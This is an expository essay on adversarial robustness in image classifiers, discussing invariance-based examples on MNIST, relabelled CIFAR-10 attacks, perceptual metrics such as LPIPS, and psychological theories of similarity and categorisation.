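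The certificate makes this outcome almost inevitable. A classifier that always kept the original label would agree with people only when they also kept it, which they did for 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The certified network behaved almost exactly like such a classifier.

Out of 100 test digits, about 87 have a ball in which the network's answer is certified to be constant, and about 88 have a ball containing an image that people read as another digit. At least 75 must have both, and for those digits the certificate implies that the network is wrong about some image in the ball.

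It is less clear that defended networks do worse than ordinary ones. The 2019 paper compared six networks on the examples that people had relabelled. All six labelled 99% of clean digits correctly. The table shows how often each gave the new label that people gave:

| Network | Distance it defends against | l0 examples | l-infinity examples, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 54% | 0% |
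| ABS | several | 58% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | several | 47% | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | l0 | 38% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | l-infinity | 56% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | l2 | 27% | 5% |

ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", compares an image with what a generative model of each digit can produce. Binary ABS rounds the pixels first. The sparse Fourier defence tries to remove isolated pixel changes before classifying.

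Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that networks with more l0 robustness agree with people less. The l0 column partly supports this. The sparse Fourier defence and Binary ABS agree with people less than the undefended network does, but ABS agrees slightly more. The l-infinity column can't be used for this comparison, because the undefended network also gave the original label every time. That column covers only about 21 images, so the 5% is a single image.

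In the 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues made the stronger claim that defences against sensitivity-based attacks "actively harm" accuracy on invariance-based ones. The best argument for this comes from certified networks. An undefended network's label might change when a faint stroke turns one digit into another, but a certified network's label can't if the new image is still inside the ball, because the network gives every image there the same label.

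"Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" traces the problem to what it calls overly robust features in standard datasets. Nearly all MNIST pixel values are close to 0 or 1, so whether a pixel is above 0.5 predicts the digit about as well as its exact value does. Almost no change smaller than 0.5 alters that feature. A network can therefore score very well on both clean and robust accuracy with features that don't register faint strokes, and the test set doesn't reveal the problem.

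### Why changing epsilon doesn't solve the problem

An obvious response is to choose a smaller epsilon. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this exchanges one kind of error for another. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of a different class, not counting garbage. There are two cases:

- **Epsilon is at least ε*(x).** The ball around x contains an image of another class. A classifier with a constant answer throughout the ball must be wrong about either that image or x itself.
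- **Epsilon is smaller than ε*(x).** Robustness no longer forces this error. But images that show the same thing as x and are more than epsilon away get no protection, and the classifier may change its answer on them.

The one-pixel images from earlier, which are dark up to level 127 and light from 128, show both cases. With an epsilon of 8, a classifier that answers "dark" throughout the ball around level 125 is wrong about the six light levels in it, 128 to 133. For level 20, ε*(x) is 108 levels, so an epsilon of 8 is needlessly small. It covers only levels 12 to 28 and leaves the other dark levels unprotected.

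Giving each image its own epsilon removes the forced errors but not the gaps. Level 125 can have an epsilon of at most 2, which protects only levels 123 to 127. A ball around 125 that reached the dark image at level 20 would need a radius of 105, and it would also contain every light level from 128 to 230. A few more dark training images would fill the gap when images have one pixel, but no realistic dataset could fill the gaps when they have 784.

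Under l-infinity distance, an image x can be closer to some image of another class than to some image of its own class. When that happens, no radius around x can include all of its own class and exclude the others. In MNIST, some pairs of digits are also much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, which Jacobsen and colleagues gave as a reason why one epsilon may not suit a whole dataset.

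The 2019 paper also gives an artificial example in which a single classifier has both faults. The task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It's still right about nearly 100% of test points, because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute very little to the distance.

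For any point on the inner sphere, the distance the classifier measures is at most 1, which is below its cut-off, so moving the point along the sphere never changes the classification. A test for sensitivity-based examples on the inner sphere therefore finds none. But increasing the ten ignored coordinates moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner".

The faults are reversed on the outer sphere, where someone can shrink the measured coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones so that the point stays on the sphere but the classifier's answer changes to "inner". Neither kind of test finds the errors that the other does.

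### Why the gap between MNIST classes gave no warning

These results may seem to conflict with the gap of 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes, which is more than twice the usual limit of 0.3. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that with such a gap, even a simple kind of network can reach 100% certified accuracy on MNIST.

But the gap is between images in the dataset, which doesn't include the altered digits. Suppose we take a 1 from the training set and add the strokes of a 4 at a brightness of 0.3. Every 4 in the training set is at least 0.737 from the original 1, and the altered image is only 0.3 from that 1, so each of those 4s is at least 0.437 from the altered image. The altered image is therefore closer in l-infinity distance to the 1 it came from than to any 4 in the training set. People who read it as a 4 are responding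 to the shape of the strokes, even though the strokes are much fainter than in any real 4.

At a radius of 0.4, the balls around the two closest training digits with different labels overlap, because the digits are 0.737 apart, less than twice the radius. No classifier can therefore reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set.

### Does this happen only on MNIST?

A reasonable objection is that these experiments use one very simple dataset and allow very large changes. On MNIST, each pixel may change by 30% or 40% of its range, whereas the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is about 3%.

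Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledged that MNIST is usually a poor choice for research on adversarial examples. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which researchers considered robustness close to solved. Its pixels are nearly black and white and its classes are well separated, so it should be the dataset where giving the same label to all images within a fixed pixel distance of an original is most likely to match human judgement. This is a good reason to test the claims made about MNIST, but it doesn't show whether smaller pixel changes can alter an image's label.

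Their one example from natural photographs doesn't settle this either. In an ImageNet picture labelled "tennis ball", a change of size 24.3 in l2 distance is almost invisible, while one of size 23.2 removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. Jacobsen and colleagues noted that the case is ambiguous because the original picture contains both objects. The changes are also nearly 50 times the usual l2 limit on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet pictures have many more pixels.

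### Relabelled photographs at 8/255

Better evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who fitted curves to the results of hundreds of training runs on CIFAR-10. They projected that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data. To find out why, they looked at the images their best network got wrong.

That network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it misclassified 2,629 test images under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image and marked their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can read images, also labelled the attacked versions.

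The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and each was at least 21% less accurate. If we assume they would have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy across the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the level where the curves flatten out.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, or about 7% of the full test set. They divided the invalid images into two types:

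- **Deceptive** images, 39% of the invalid ones, clearly show an object of the wrong class. The network and most of the people gave them the same new label.
- **Ambiguous** images, the other 61%, don't clearly show anything.

The ambiguous images would probably count as garbage by the standard of Tramèr and colleagues. About 280 images, just under 3% of the test set, are deceptive. That rate is far lower than on MNIST, but the changes are also about a tenth of the size. The figure is also likely to be an undercount, because the attack was designed to change the network's answer, not a person's. Nobody examined the balls around the 7,371 images on which the attack failed.

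The study is small, and raters from the research team knew what it was about. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people sometimes have trouble classifying even the originals. But the raters had ample opportunity to give the original label, and the rule for validity was lenient, requiring only one confident person. It seems very likely that a change of 8/255 is enough to alter the true label of some CIFAR-10 images, although the exact share is uncertain.

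Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change the class a person sees. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network has had robust training. Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a strongly defended one may have to add something that looks like a feature of the new class. Bartoldson and colleagues saw attacks add features of birds, deer and dogs. The assumption that small changes preserve the label therefore becomes less reliable as defences improve.

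Small changes that alter what an image appears to show can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that, after the ten-step attack used in adversarial training, looks like either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call the altered picture a horse.

### Errors in both directions

The MNIST examples make robust accuracy too high, because it counts the classifier as correct when its prediction stays the same even though the true label has changed. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images make it too low, because the network's prediction changes to match what people see and this counts as an error.

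Some recent theoretical work separates these cases. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines an adversarial change as one that preserves the true label, so the deceptive images wouldn't count against a network. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) points out that the standard robust error counts both changes that preserve the label and changes that don't, so it is an upper bound on vulnerability to label-preserving changes. The standard robust error leaves out invariance-based examples, so it isn't an upper bound on all the mistakes in a ball.

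Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Without them, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but the list of invalid images came from attacks on one network. An attack on another network would alter the same photographs differently and might make a different set invalid. Removing images also doesn't address the problem of a network keeping its answer when the answer should change.

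*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives later, much weaker evidence for the same point. It describes a lecture at EPFL where the audience saw two successfully attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and chose the same wrong labels as the network. The note concludes that researchers should reconsider the assumption that changes of 8/255 never alter the class people see. Two images can't show how often this happens, and the short list may have steered the audience towards the network's answers.

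## Pixel distance, perceived similarity and the search for a better distance

An l-infinity ball around a photograph can contain images that people label differently. One response is to look for a better distance, because l-infinity distance compares pixel values one at a time and people don't look at pictures that way. The assumption that nearby images share a label might hold under a distance closer to human perception.

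### Two claims about nearness

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, separated two claims that researchers rely on when they use a pixel distance to measure how similar two images look. For a given distance and epsilon:

- Nearness is **sufficient** for similarity if any two images within epsilon of each other look alike.
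- Nearness is **necessary** for similarity if any two images that look alike are within epsilon of each other.

When a small l-infinity distance doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, the epsilon-ball contains images that look different from the original, and adversarial training may teach a network to mislabel them. A network with perfect robust accuracy can also still fail on images that look the same as the original but lie outside the ball.

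### Similar images that are far apart

In a 32-by-32-pixel black-and-white checkerboard where each square is a single pixel, shifting the pattern one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 3,072 values, three color values per pixel, change by their full range. The l-infinity distance between the two images is 1 and the l2 distance is about 55.4, both the largest possible, but a viewer sees the same fine checkerboard.

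In l2 distance, the shifted copy of the checkerboard is farther from the original than any other image is. A photograph of a cat is closer, and a plain grey square is only half as far away. Any l2 or l-infinity ball around the original that includes the shifted copy also includes every other possible image.

Ordinary photographs show the same problem less dramatically. Engstrom and colleagues fooled networks by slightly shifting and rotating small photographs, so that a network labelled a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Sharif and colleagues found that these two altered pictures were at least 0.87 from the originals in l-infinity distance and at least 15.83 in l2 distance, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 0.031 and 0.5. Defences against small pixel changes don't stop this kind of attack.

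### Close images that look different

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with two altered copies. In one, a pineapple has replaced the bird, and the other has random noise that people can't see. Both copies are at an l2 distance of 19 from the original.

This is possible because the l2 distance adds up squared changes regardless of where they are. Suppose the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks. An l2 change of 19 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by about 5% of its range. A change of the same l2 size could move every value in a patch of about 37 by 37 pixels by 30% of its range. That patch is less than 3% of the picture, but it's large enough to hide a small object.

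A classifier that is robust to every l2 change of size 19 must therefore call the pineapple a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this will happen in any dataset with small objects. Small l-infinity changes can't be concentrated in this way, but their pattern still matters. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Co and colleagues in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of that size has no such effect.

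Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency with 399 people recruited online, who each chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial examples designed to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered by similar amounts to fool both. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

| Distance and size of change | Dataset | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
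|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, about 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited 75 digit images by hand while watching the network's predictions. Automated attacks produced the CIFAR-10 images. The l2 attack started from a version of the picture that was at the chosen distance from the original but looked very different from it. The l-infinity attack lowered a measure of visual similarity to the original after each step.

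The digit result is the clearest because people were nearly as confident about the edited digits as about the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so most of them apparently saw a different digit. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 in the l-infinity test, which suggests that many pictures had become unclear. The CIFAR-10 changes were also much larger than usual. The l-infinity change of 0.1 is more than three times the usual limit, and the l2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

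The study compared labels because people's ratings of how similar two images are would be hard to interpret. If people label two images differently, the images are not alike in the relevant way. But people can agree that both images show a cat and still see that one has been altered. The study is better evidence about whether small changes affect the labels people give than about whether people notice the changes.

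### From pixels to network signals

Structural similarity (SSIM), an older alternative to pixel distances, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. A score of 1 means two images are identical. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can give low scores to images that look alike and high scores to images that look different. The horse and its slightly altered copy scored only 0.36, while pictures of two different animals scored 0.89. One of those two pictures scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself.

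Combining several flawed distances doesn't automatically help. If we require all of them to be small, we still exclude every similar-looking image that any one of them excludes. If we require only one to be small, we still admit every different-looking image that any one of them admits.

The most widely used learned distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang et al., 2018) introduced it and found that signals inside neural networks match people's similarity judgements much better than SSIM, even when the networks are trained without labels.

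Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a simple version of LPIPS that works as follows:

1. Feed both images to an image classifier and record the signals in each of its layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of signals so that its length is 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
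4. Join everything into one long list for each image, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

Suppose a layer has two signals at some position, with strengths 3 and 4 for one image and 4 and 3 for another. After scaling they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. An image with strengths 6 and 8 would also scale to (0.6, 0.8), so it would match the first image exactly at that position.

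To check LPIPS against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people photographs and adversarial copies for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance for each type of attack correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people noticed a difference. But a correlation between averages doesn't show that LPIPS matches human perception for individual pairs. Participants also judged whether the picture had changed, not whether it still showed the same thing.

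### Training against LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues then replaced the l-infinity ball in adversarial training with an LPIPS ball, hoping to protect networks against many kinds of small change at once, including kinds not seen in training.

They tested this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using five kinds of attack: l-infinity changes, l2 changes, small spatial distortions, colour changes and changes to the data in JPEG compression. The "all five" column below gives the share of test images on which all five attacks failed. The last column gives results for a separate attack that searches within an LPIPS ball.

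| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | Spatial | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training against LPIPS more than doubled the best result against all five attacks, although none of them were used in training. This supports the idea that LPIPS groups together changes that pixel distances treat as very different. However, the training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs and against the l-infinity attack.

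Accuracy is much lower in the last column, which shows results for the LPIPS attack. This attack raises the network's loss and adds a penalty whenever the altered image leaves the LPIPS ball. It reduced even the network trained against LPIPS to 2.4% accuracy, and the best network on CIFAR-10 fell to 9.8%. Training gave these networks broad protection against weaker attacks but very little robustness within the LPIPS ball.

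### Attacking the distance

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can also target the distance itself. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used sets containing a reference image and two distorted versions of it. They kept the 12,227 sets in which every human judge had chosen the same version as more similar to the reference. They then made imperceptible changes to the chosen version until its distance from the reference was larger than the other version's.

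Every distance studied was vulnerable to attacks, including one that changes a single pixel. Some images altered to attack LPIPS also worked against other distances. So an image can look the same as the original and still be outside the original's LPIPS ball, and images don't have to be close in LPIPS to look similar either.

Researchers have tried to make the distances themselves robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) uses a network whose output provably can't change by more than the image changes in l2 distance.

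In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) got much better results from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They compared several distances on two collections of human judgements, NIGHTS and BAPPS, which also use sets of three images. The attacks changed the reference image by at most 4/255. Each figure is the share of cases in which the distance matched the human judgement.

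| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | BAPPS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, a leading distance from 2023 | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The NIGHTS result is impressive, but the problem isn't solved. On BAPPS, even the robust CLIP distance does much worse under attack than guessing, which would be right half the time.

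These methods also rely on pixel distance. LipSim's guarantee covers small l2 changes. Croce and colleagues trained their networks to give every image within 4/255 of a photograph either the photograph's label or nearly the same internal description. Both methods assume that sufficiently small pixel changes leave an image essentially the same, so they can't provide independent evidence that this is true.

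Adversarial training brought CLIP's judgements of similarity closer to people's. Before any tuning on NIGHTS, it raised one network's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary classification tasks.

Measures of perceived similarity still have weaknesses under simple edits. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports that rotating a picture by 30 degrees lowers its SSIM score to 0.207 and increases its LPIPS distance from the original. The paper's own measure combines three kinds of network features and scores at least 0.748 under crops, flips, rotation and partial covering. Those tests used standard edits, and a deliberate search for failures would be a harder test.

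*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies similar ideas to perceptual hashes, short codes used to recognise copies of an image. It evaluates eight hashing systems, measuring how often attacks succeed and how often unrelated images match. Both measurements are necessary because a hash that matched every pair of images would be impossible to evade.

### Using the oracle's own features

Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, defined robustness using the features that the labelling oracle uses. For handwritten digits, these might describe the strokes and leave out the background.

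On their definition, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example for an image x if:

1. the classifier gives x and x′ different labels;
2. the oracle gives them the same label;
3. their features are close together in the oracle's feature space.

The second condition means that the definition doesn't need the label-preservation assumption.

Wang and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional points at its borders, a classifier is robust in this sense exactly when images that are close in the oracle's feature space are also close in the classifier's. A single unnecessary feature can destroy this robustness. Suppose an oracle labels an image A whenever its "shape" value is positive, and a classifier labels it A whenever shape plus background brightness is positive. Both label an image with shape 0.3 and background 0 as A. If we lower the background to −0.5, the classifier's total falls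 to −0.2 and it labels the image B. The oracle ignores the background, so the image hasn't moved in the oracle's feature space.

This definition compares only images to which the oracle gives the same label, so a classifier can ignore features that matter and still count as robust. Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust under it, and they conclude that we should want both robustness and accuracy. But high accuracy on test images, even combined with this kind of robustness, doesn't rule out the invariance-based errors found on digits.

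They also simplify the definition, which brings the old assumption back. They drop the second condition if the oracle's answers change abruptly only at a negligible set of points, arguing that images with close enough features will then share a label. This doesn't follow for a fixed limit, because images on either side of a border can be close and have different labels, like the dark and light one-pixel images from earlier.

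A more practical difficulty is finding out what the oracle's features are. Wang and colleagues point to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual system, as where people make classification decisions. Adversarial training doesn't seem to make networks more similar to it. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with brain activity in IT and an earlier area, V4, and found no improvement in similarity. Networks with similar adversarial training closely resembled one another, so they seem to have learned shared features that differ from the brain's.

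Wang and colleagues also considered the objection that if we could easily model the oracle, we wouldn't need a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues later formalized a version of this idea as a lemma about distances.

### Aligned distances

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance **aligned** with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. In symbols, if x and x₁ have the same true label and x₂ has a different one, then

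dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

The l2 distance fails this test on the checkerboard, because the checkerboard is closer to a photograph of a cat than to a shifted copy of itself.

They prove in a lemma that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, by showing how to turn either one into the other.

With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we can correctly classify every image in those classes. For CIFAR-10, that means ten labelled photographs. To classify a new image, we measure its distance from each of the ten and copy the label of the closest. If the new image shows a cat, the example cat is the only example in its class. By the definition of alignment, the example cat must then be the closest, so the label is correct. The same argument works for the other nine classes.

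**From a classifier to a distance.** Suppose we have a classifier that is always right. We can define the distance between two images as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, because images of the same class are always closer to each other than images of different classes.

This trivial distance makes the label-preservation assumption true. With an epsilon of 0.5, the ball around an image of a cat contains every cat image and nothing else. But we can't tell which images are in the ball without already knowing which ones show cats.

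It also means that robust accuracy no longer measures a property separate from correctness. A classifier counts as robust on a test image of a cat only if it correctly labels every possible image of a cat, so a single mistake makes it fail on all the cats in the test set. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can only be a multiple of 10%, depending on how many classes the classifier gets completely right.

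Using an imperfect classifier to define the distance would be worse. If we built the 0-or-1 distance from the classifier we wanted to test, the classifier's label would by definition be constant in every ball, so it would pass on every test image it labelled correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained some networks using LPIPS distances computed from those same networks, but they used a separate network to set the limits for the final LPIPS attacks.

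### Distances that work nearby or most of the time

The lemma applies only to distances that are correct for every image, and it doesn't show that aligned distances are impossible. Robust accuracy requires only that the images within epsilon of each test image share its label, so other images of the same class can be any distance away.

Some partial improvements don't require a classifier. For example, we could shift one image by up to one pixel in any direction and take the smallest l-infinity distance to the other. The checkerboard and its shifted copy would then be at distance 0. But this can only make distances smaller, so the new epsilon-ball contains every image in the old one, including any with a different true label.

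It is easier to ensure that all the images in a ball share a label when the ball is small, because it contains fewer images. If we know that they do, one labelled example is enough to classify the whole ball. With an aligned distance, one example is enough to identify every image in its class. With smaller balls, we need enough examples for the balls around them to cover the class. In the one-pixel task from earlier, where levels 0 to 127 are dark, eight balls with a radius of 8 levels can cover all the dark images. Covering every possible CIFAR-10-sized image would take at least 15³⁰⁷² balls of that radius.

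A distance could also be right for most test images and wrong for a few. If 3% of the balls contain an image with a different true label, robust accuracy can differ by at most three percentage points from the share of test images on which the classifier is correct throughout the ball. That might be good enough for many purposes, but someone has to establish the 3%, and checking ordinary images isn't enough because only a deliberate search might find the exceptions.

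Croce and colleagues, for example, sorted images into "safe", "unsafe" and an intermediate class by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection, with 500 images per class. An aligned distance would make no mistakes even with only one example per class. Using their robust CLIP distance without tuning it on NIGHTS, they correctly sorted 88.6% of safe images and 92.2% of unsafe ones. When an attacker could change each image by up to 8/255, those figures fell to 50.6% and 75.0%.

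## Whether similarity decides what class a thing belongs to

Croce and colleagues classified each image by finding the most similar labelled image and copying its label. This follows an old idea about classes, that a thing is a cat because it resembles other cats. If this idea is right, a good enough measure of similarity would determine the class of any image. Psychologists and philosophers have debated this idea for decades.

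Whether people sort things into classes by judging how similar they are is a separate question from whether similarity makes something a member of a class, whatever people think. Someone who sorts mushrooms by their looks, for example, may be wrong about which species they have picked. The two questions are easy to confuse. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, notes that the idea that similarity decides class can seem too obvious to dispute, since cars are clearly more similar to other cars than to trees.

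### Prototypes, stored examples and regions

The "classical view" of concepts was that every class has a definition, a list of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. *Theories*, a textbook chapter on concepts, describes the approaches that replaced this view, several of which rely on similarity.

Eleanor Rosch developed **prototype theory**, on which each class has a prototype, or most typical example, and things belong to the class whose prototype they resemble most. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch argued that human classes follow from psychological principles rather than from accidents of history or whim. The theory explains why some members seem to be better examples of a class than others. People recognise typical members faster and learn them earlier, and they are unsure about the least typical ones. *Nature of Categories* gives the example of a rug, which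 the same person might count as furniture one day and not the next.

Suppose a handwritten 1 and 7 differ only in the length of the bar at the top. The prototype of a 1 has no bar, and the prototype of a 7 has a 10 mm bar. The border is then at 5 mm. A digit with a 4.9 mm bar is a 1 and a digit with a 5.1 mm bar is a 7, although they differ by only 0.2 mm.

**Exemplar models** assume that people remember individual examples instead of a prototype. In the best-known one, Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, people compare each new thing with every example they remember. The new thing's similarity to an example at distance d is e^(−c × d), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the new thing is a digit, the probability that someone answers "1" is its total similarity to the remembered 1s divided by its total similarity to all the remembered digits.

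Suppose someone remembers 1s with bars of 0, 1 and 2 mm and 7s with bars of 8, 9 and 10 mm, and c is 1 per millimetre. The model predicts that they will answer "1" 55% of the time for a bar of 4.9 mm, 45% for 5.1 mm and 99.8% for 2 mm. The model can also make answers more decisive by raising both totals to a power before comparing them. With a power of 10, the probability of answering "1" becomes 88% at 4.9 mm and 12% at 5.1 mm.

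Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces treats things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or weight. According to *Concept Formation*, a natural category is a convex region of such a space, which means that every point between two points in the region is also in the region. If two shades both count as red, for example, every shade between them does too.

Sorting by the nearest prototype always produces convex regions if we measure straight-line distance. The points closer to prototype P than to prototype Q all lie on one side of a flat border halfway between the two. A straight line between two points on that side can't cross the border and come back. With more prototypes, the region around P is the overlap of several such sides, so a line between two of its points stays inside all of them.

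Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. Convexity certainly fails for some classes if the dimensions are pixel values. If we average the one-pixel checkerboard from earlier with its shifted copy, every pixel becomes the same grey, so a point between two checkerboards isn't a checkerboard. This means we can't apply Gärdenfors's theory to pixels, but it doesn't refute the theory itself, whose dimensions are qualities that people perceive.

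None of these theories implies that two similar things always share a class. They compare a thing with prototypes or remembered examples, whereas an epsilon-ball groups images by their similarity to one test image. That may not be enough to decide their class even if similarity theories are entirely right. (*Vagueness* uses conceptual spaces to account for borderline cases.)

### Similar in what respect?

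The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that appeals to similarity explained nothing. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and argued that "A is similar to B" means almost nothing until someone says in what respect the two are alike.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, give the example of Mary saying that John is similar to Bill. We may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once we know that, the word "similar" adds nothing.

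We can't judge how similar two things are overall by counting the properties they share, because any two things share as many properties as we care to list. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat and one of a truck both have fewer than 4,000 values, fewer than 4,001, and so on.

Satosi Watanabe showed in the 1960s that limiting the list doesn't help unless we have a reason to leave some properties out. If a property is any way of dividing two pictures of cats and one of a truck into those that have it and those that don't, there are 2³ = 8 properties. The two cats share exactly two of them, one that only the cats have and one that all three pictures have. Each cat also shares exactly two with the truck, so every pair is equally similar unless some properties count for more than others.

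Medin and colleagues take this argument seriously, but reply that the context and the act of comparing systematically determine the respects in which things are compared. They cite Barsalou's finding that people judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar in the context of pets than with no context.

They also ran an experiment with 24 students and 21 sets of three drawings, A, B and C. In 17 of the sets, B was ambiguous. In one of these, a viewer could see B as having three or four prongs, while A clearly had three and C clearly had four. Each student saw B beside either A or C and listed what the two drawings shared and how they differed.

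For the ambiguous drawings, students described B in a way that fitted the drawing shown with it about 16 times per set, and in a way that fitted the absent drawing about 5 times. The bias remained when Medin and colleagues counted only the listed differences (7.2 against 4.8). So the features people see in one drawing depend partly on the drawing they compare it with, rather than being fixed in advance.

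Medin and colleagues add that Goodman overlooked how people combine many respects in which things are similar into one judgement. If we know only that two snakes are the same length, we can infer very little about one from the other, but if an unfamiliar snake resembles a rattlesnake in many ways, we have good reason to keep away from it.

Some evidence suggests that people judge overall similarity by multiplying the similarities on each feature. If each mismatch halves the similarity, one mismatch leaves 0.5 and three leave 0.125. Nosofsky's formula works the same way, because e^(−a) × e^(−b) = e^(−(a + b)).

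Nosofsky's model also includes respects, as attention weights. Suppose a new digit differs from a remembered 1 by 2 units in bar length and 6 in slant, and from a remembered 7 by 6 in bar length and 2 in slant. With a weight of 0.5 on each dimension, both distances are 4. If people learn that the bar matters more and give it a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for slant, the distance to the 1 falls to 2.4 and the distance to the 7 rises to 5.6, so the same digit is now much more similar to the 1.

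This seems a good defence of similarity in psychology, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants one distance that determines the class of every image. Telling a 1 from a 7 involves comparing images in different respects than telling a cat from a dog, and people may need to know the possible classes before they can choose which respects matter. The l-infinity distance compares all images in the same respect, whatever the question.

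### Judged similarity is not a distance

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, attacked the assumption that similarity behaves like distance. A distance must meet three conditions:

1. Everything is at distance 0 from itself, and nothing is closer than that.
2. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
3. Going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B.

Tversky thought the first condition was doubtful for similarity, the second apparently false and the third unconvincing. He argued against the third with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all.

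Tversky tested the second condition with 21 pairs of countries, each pairing a more prominent country with a less prominent one. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. That preference might only reflect how people talk, so he also asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, students gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

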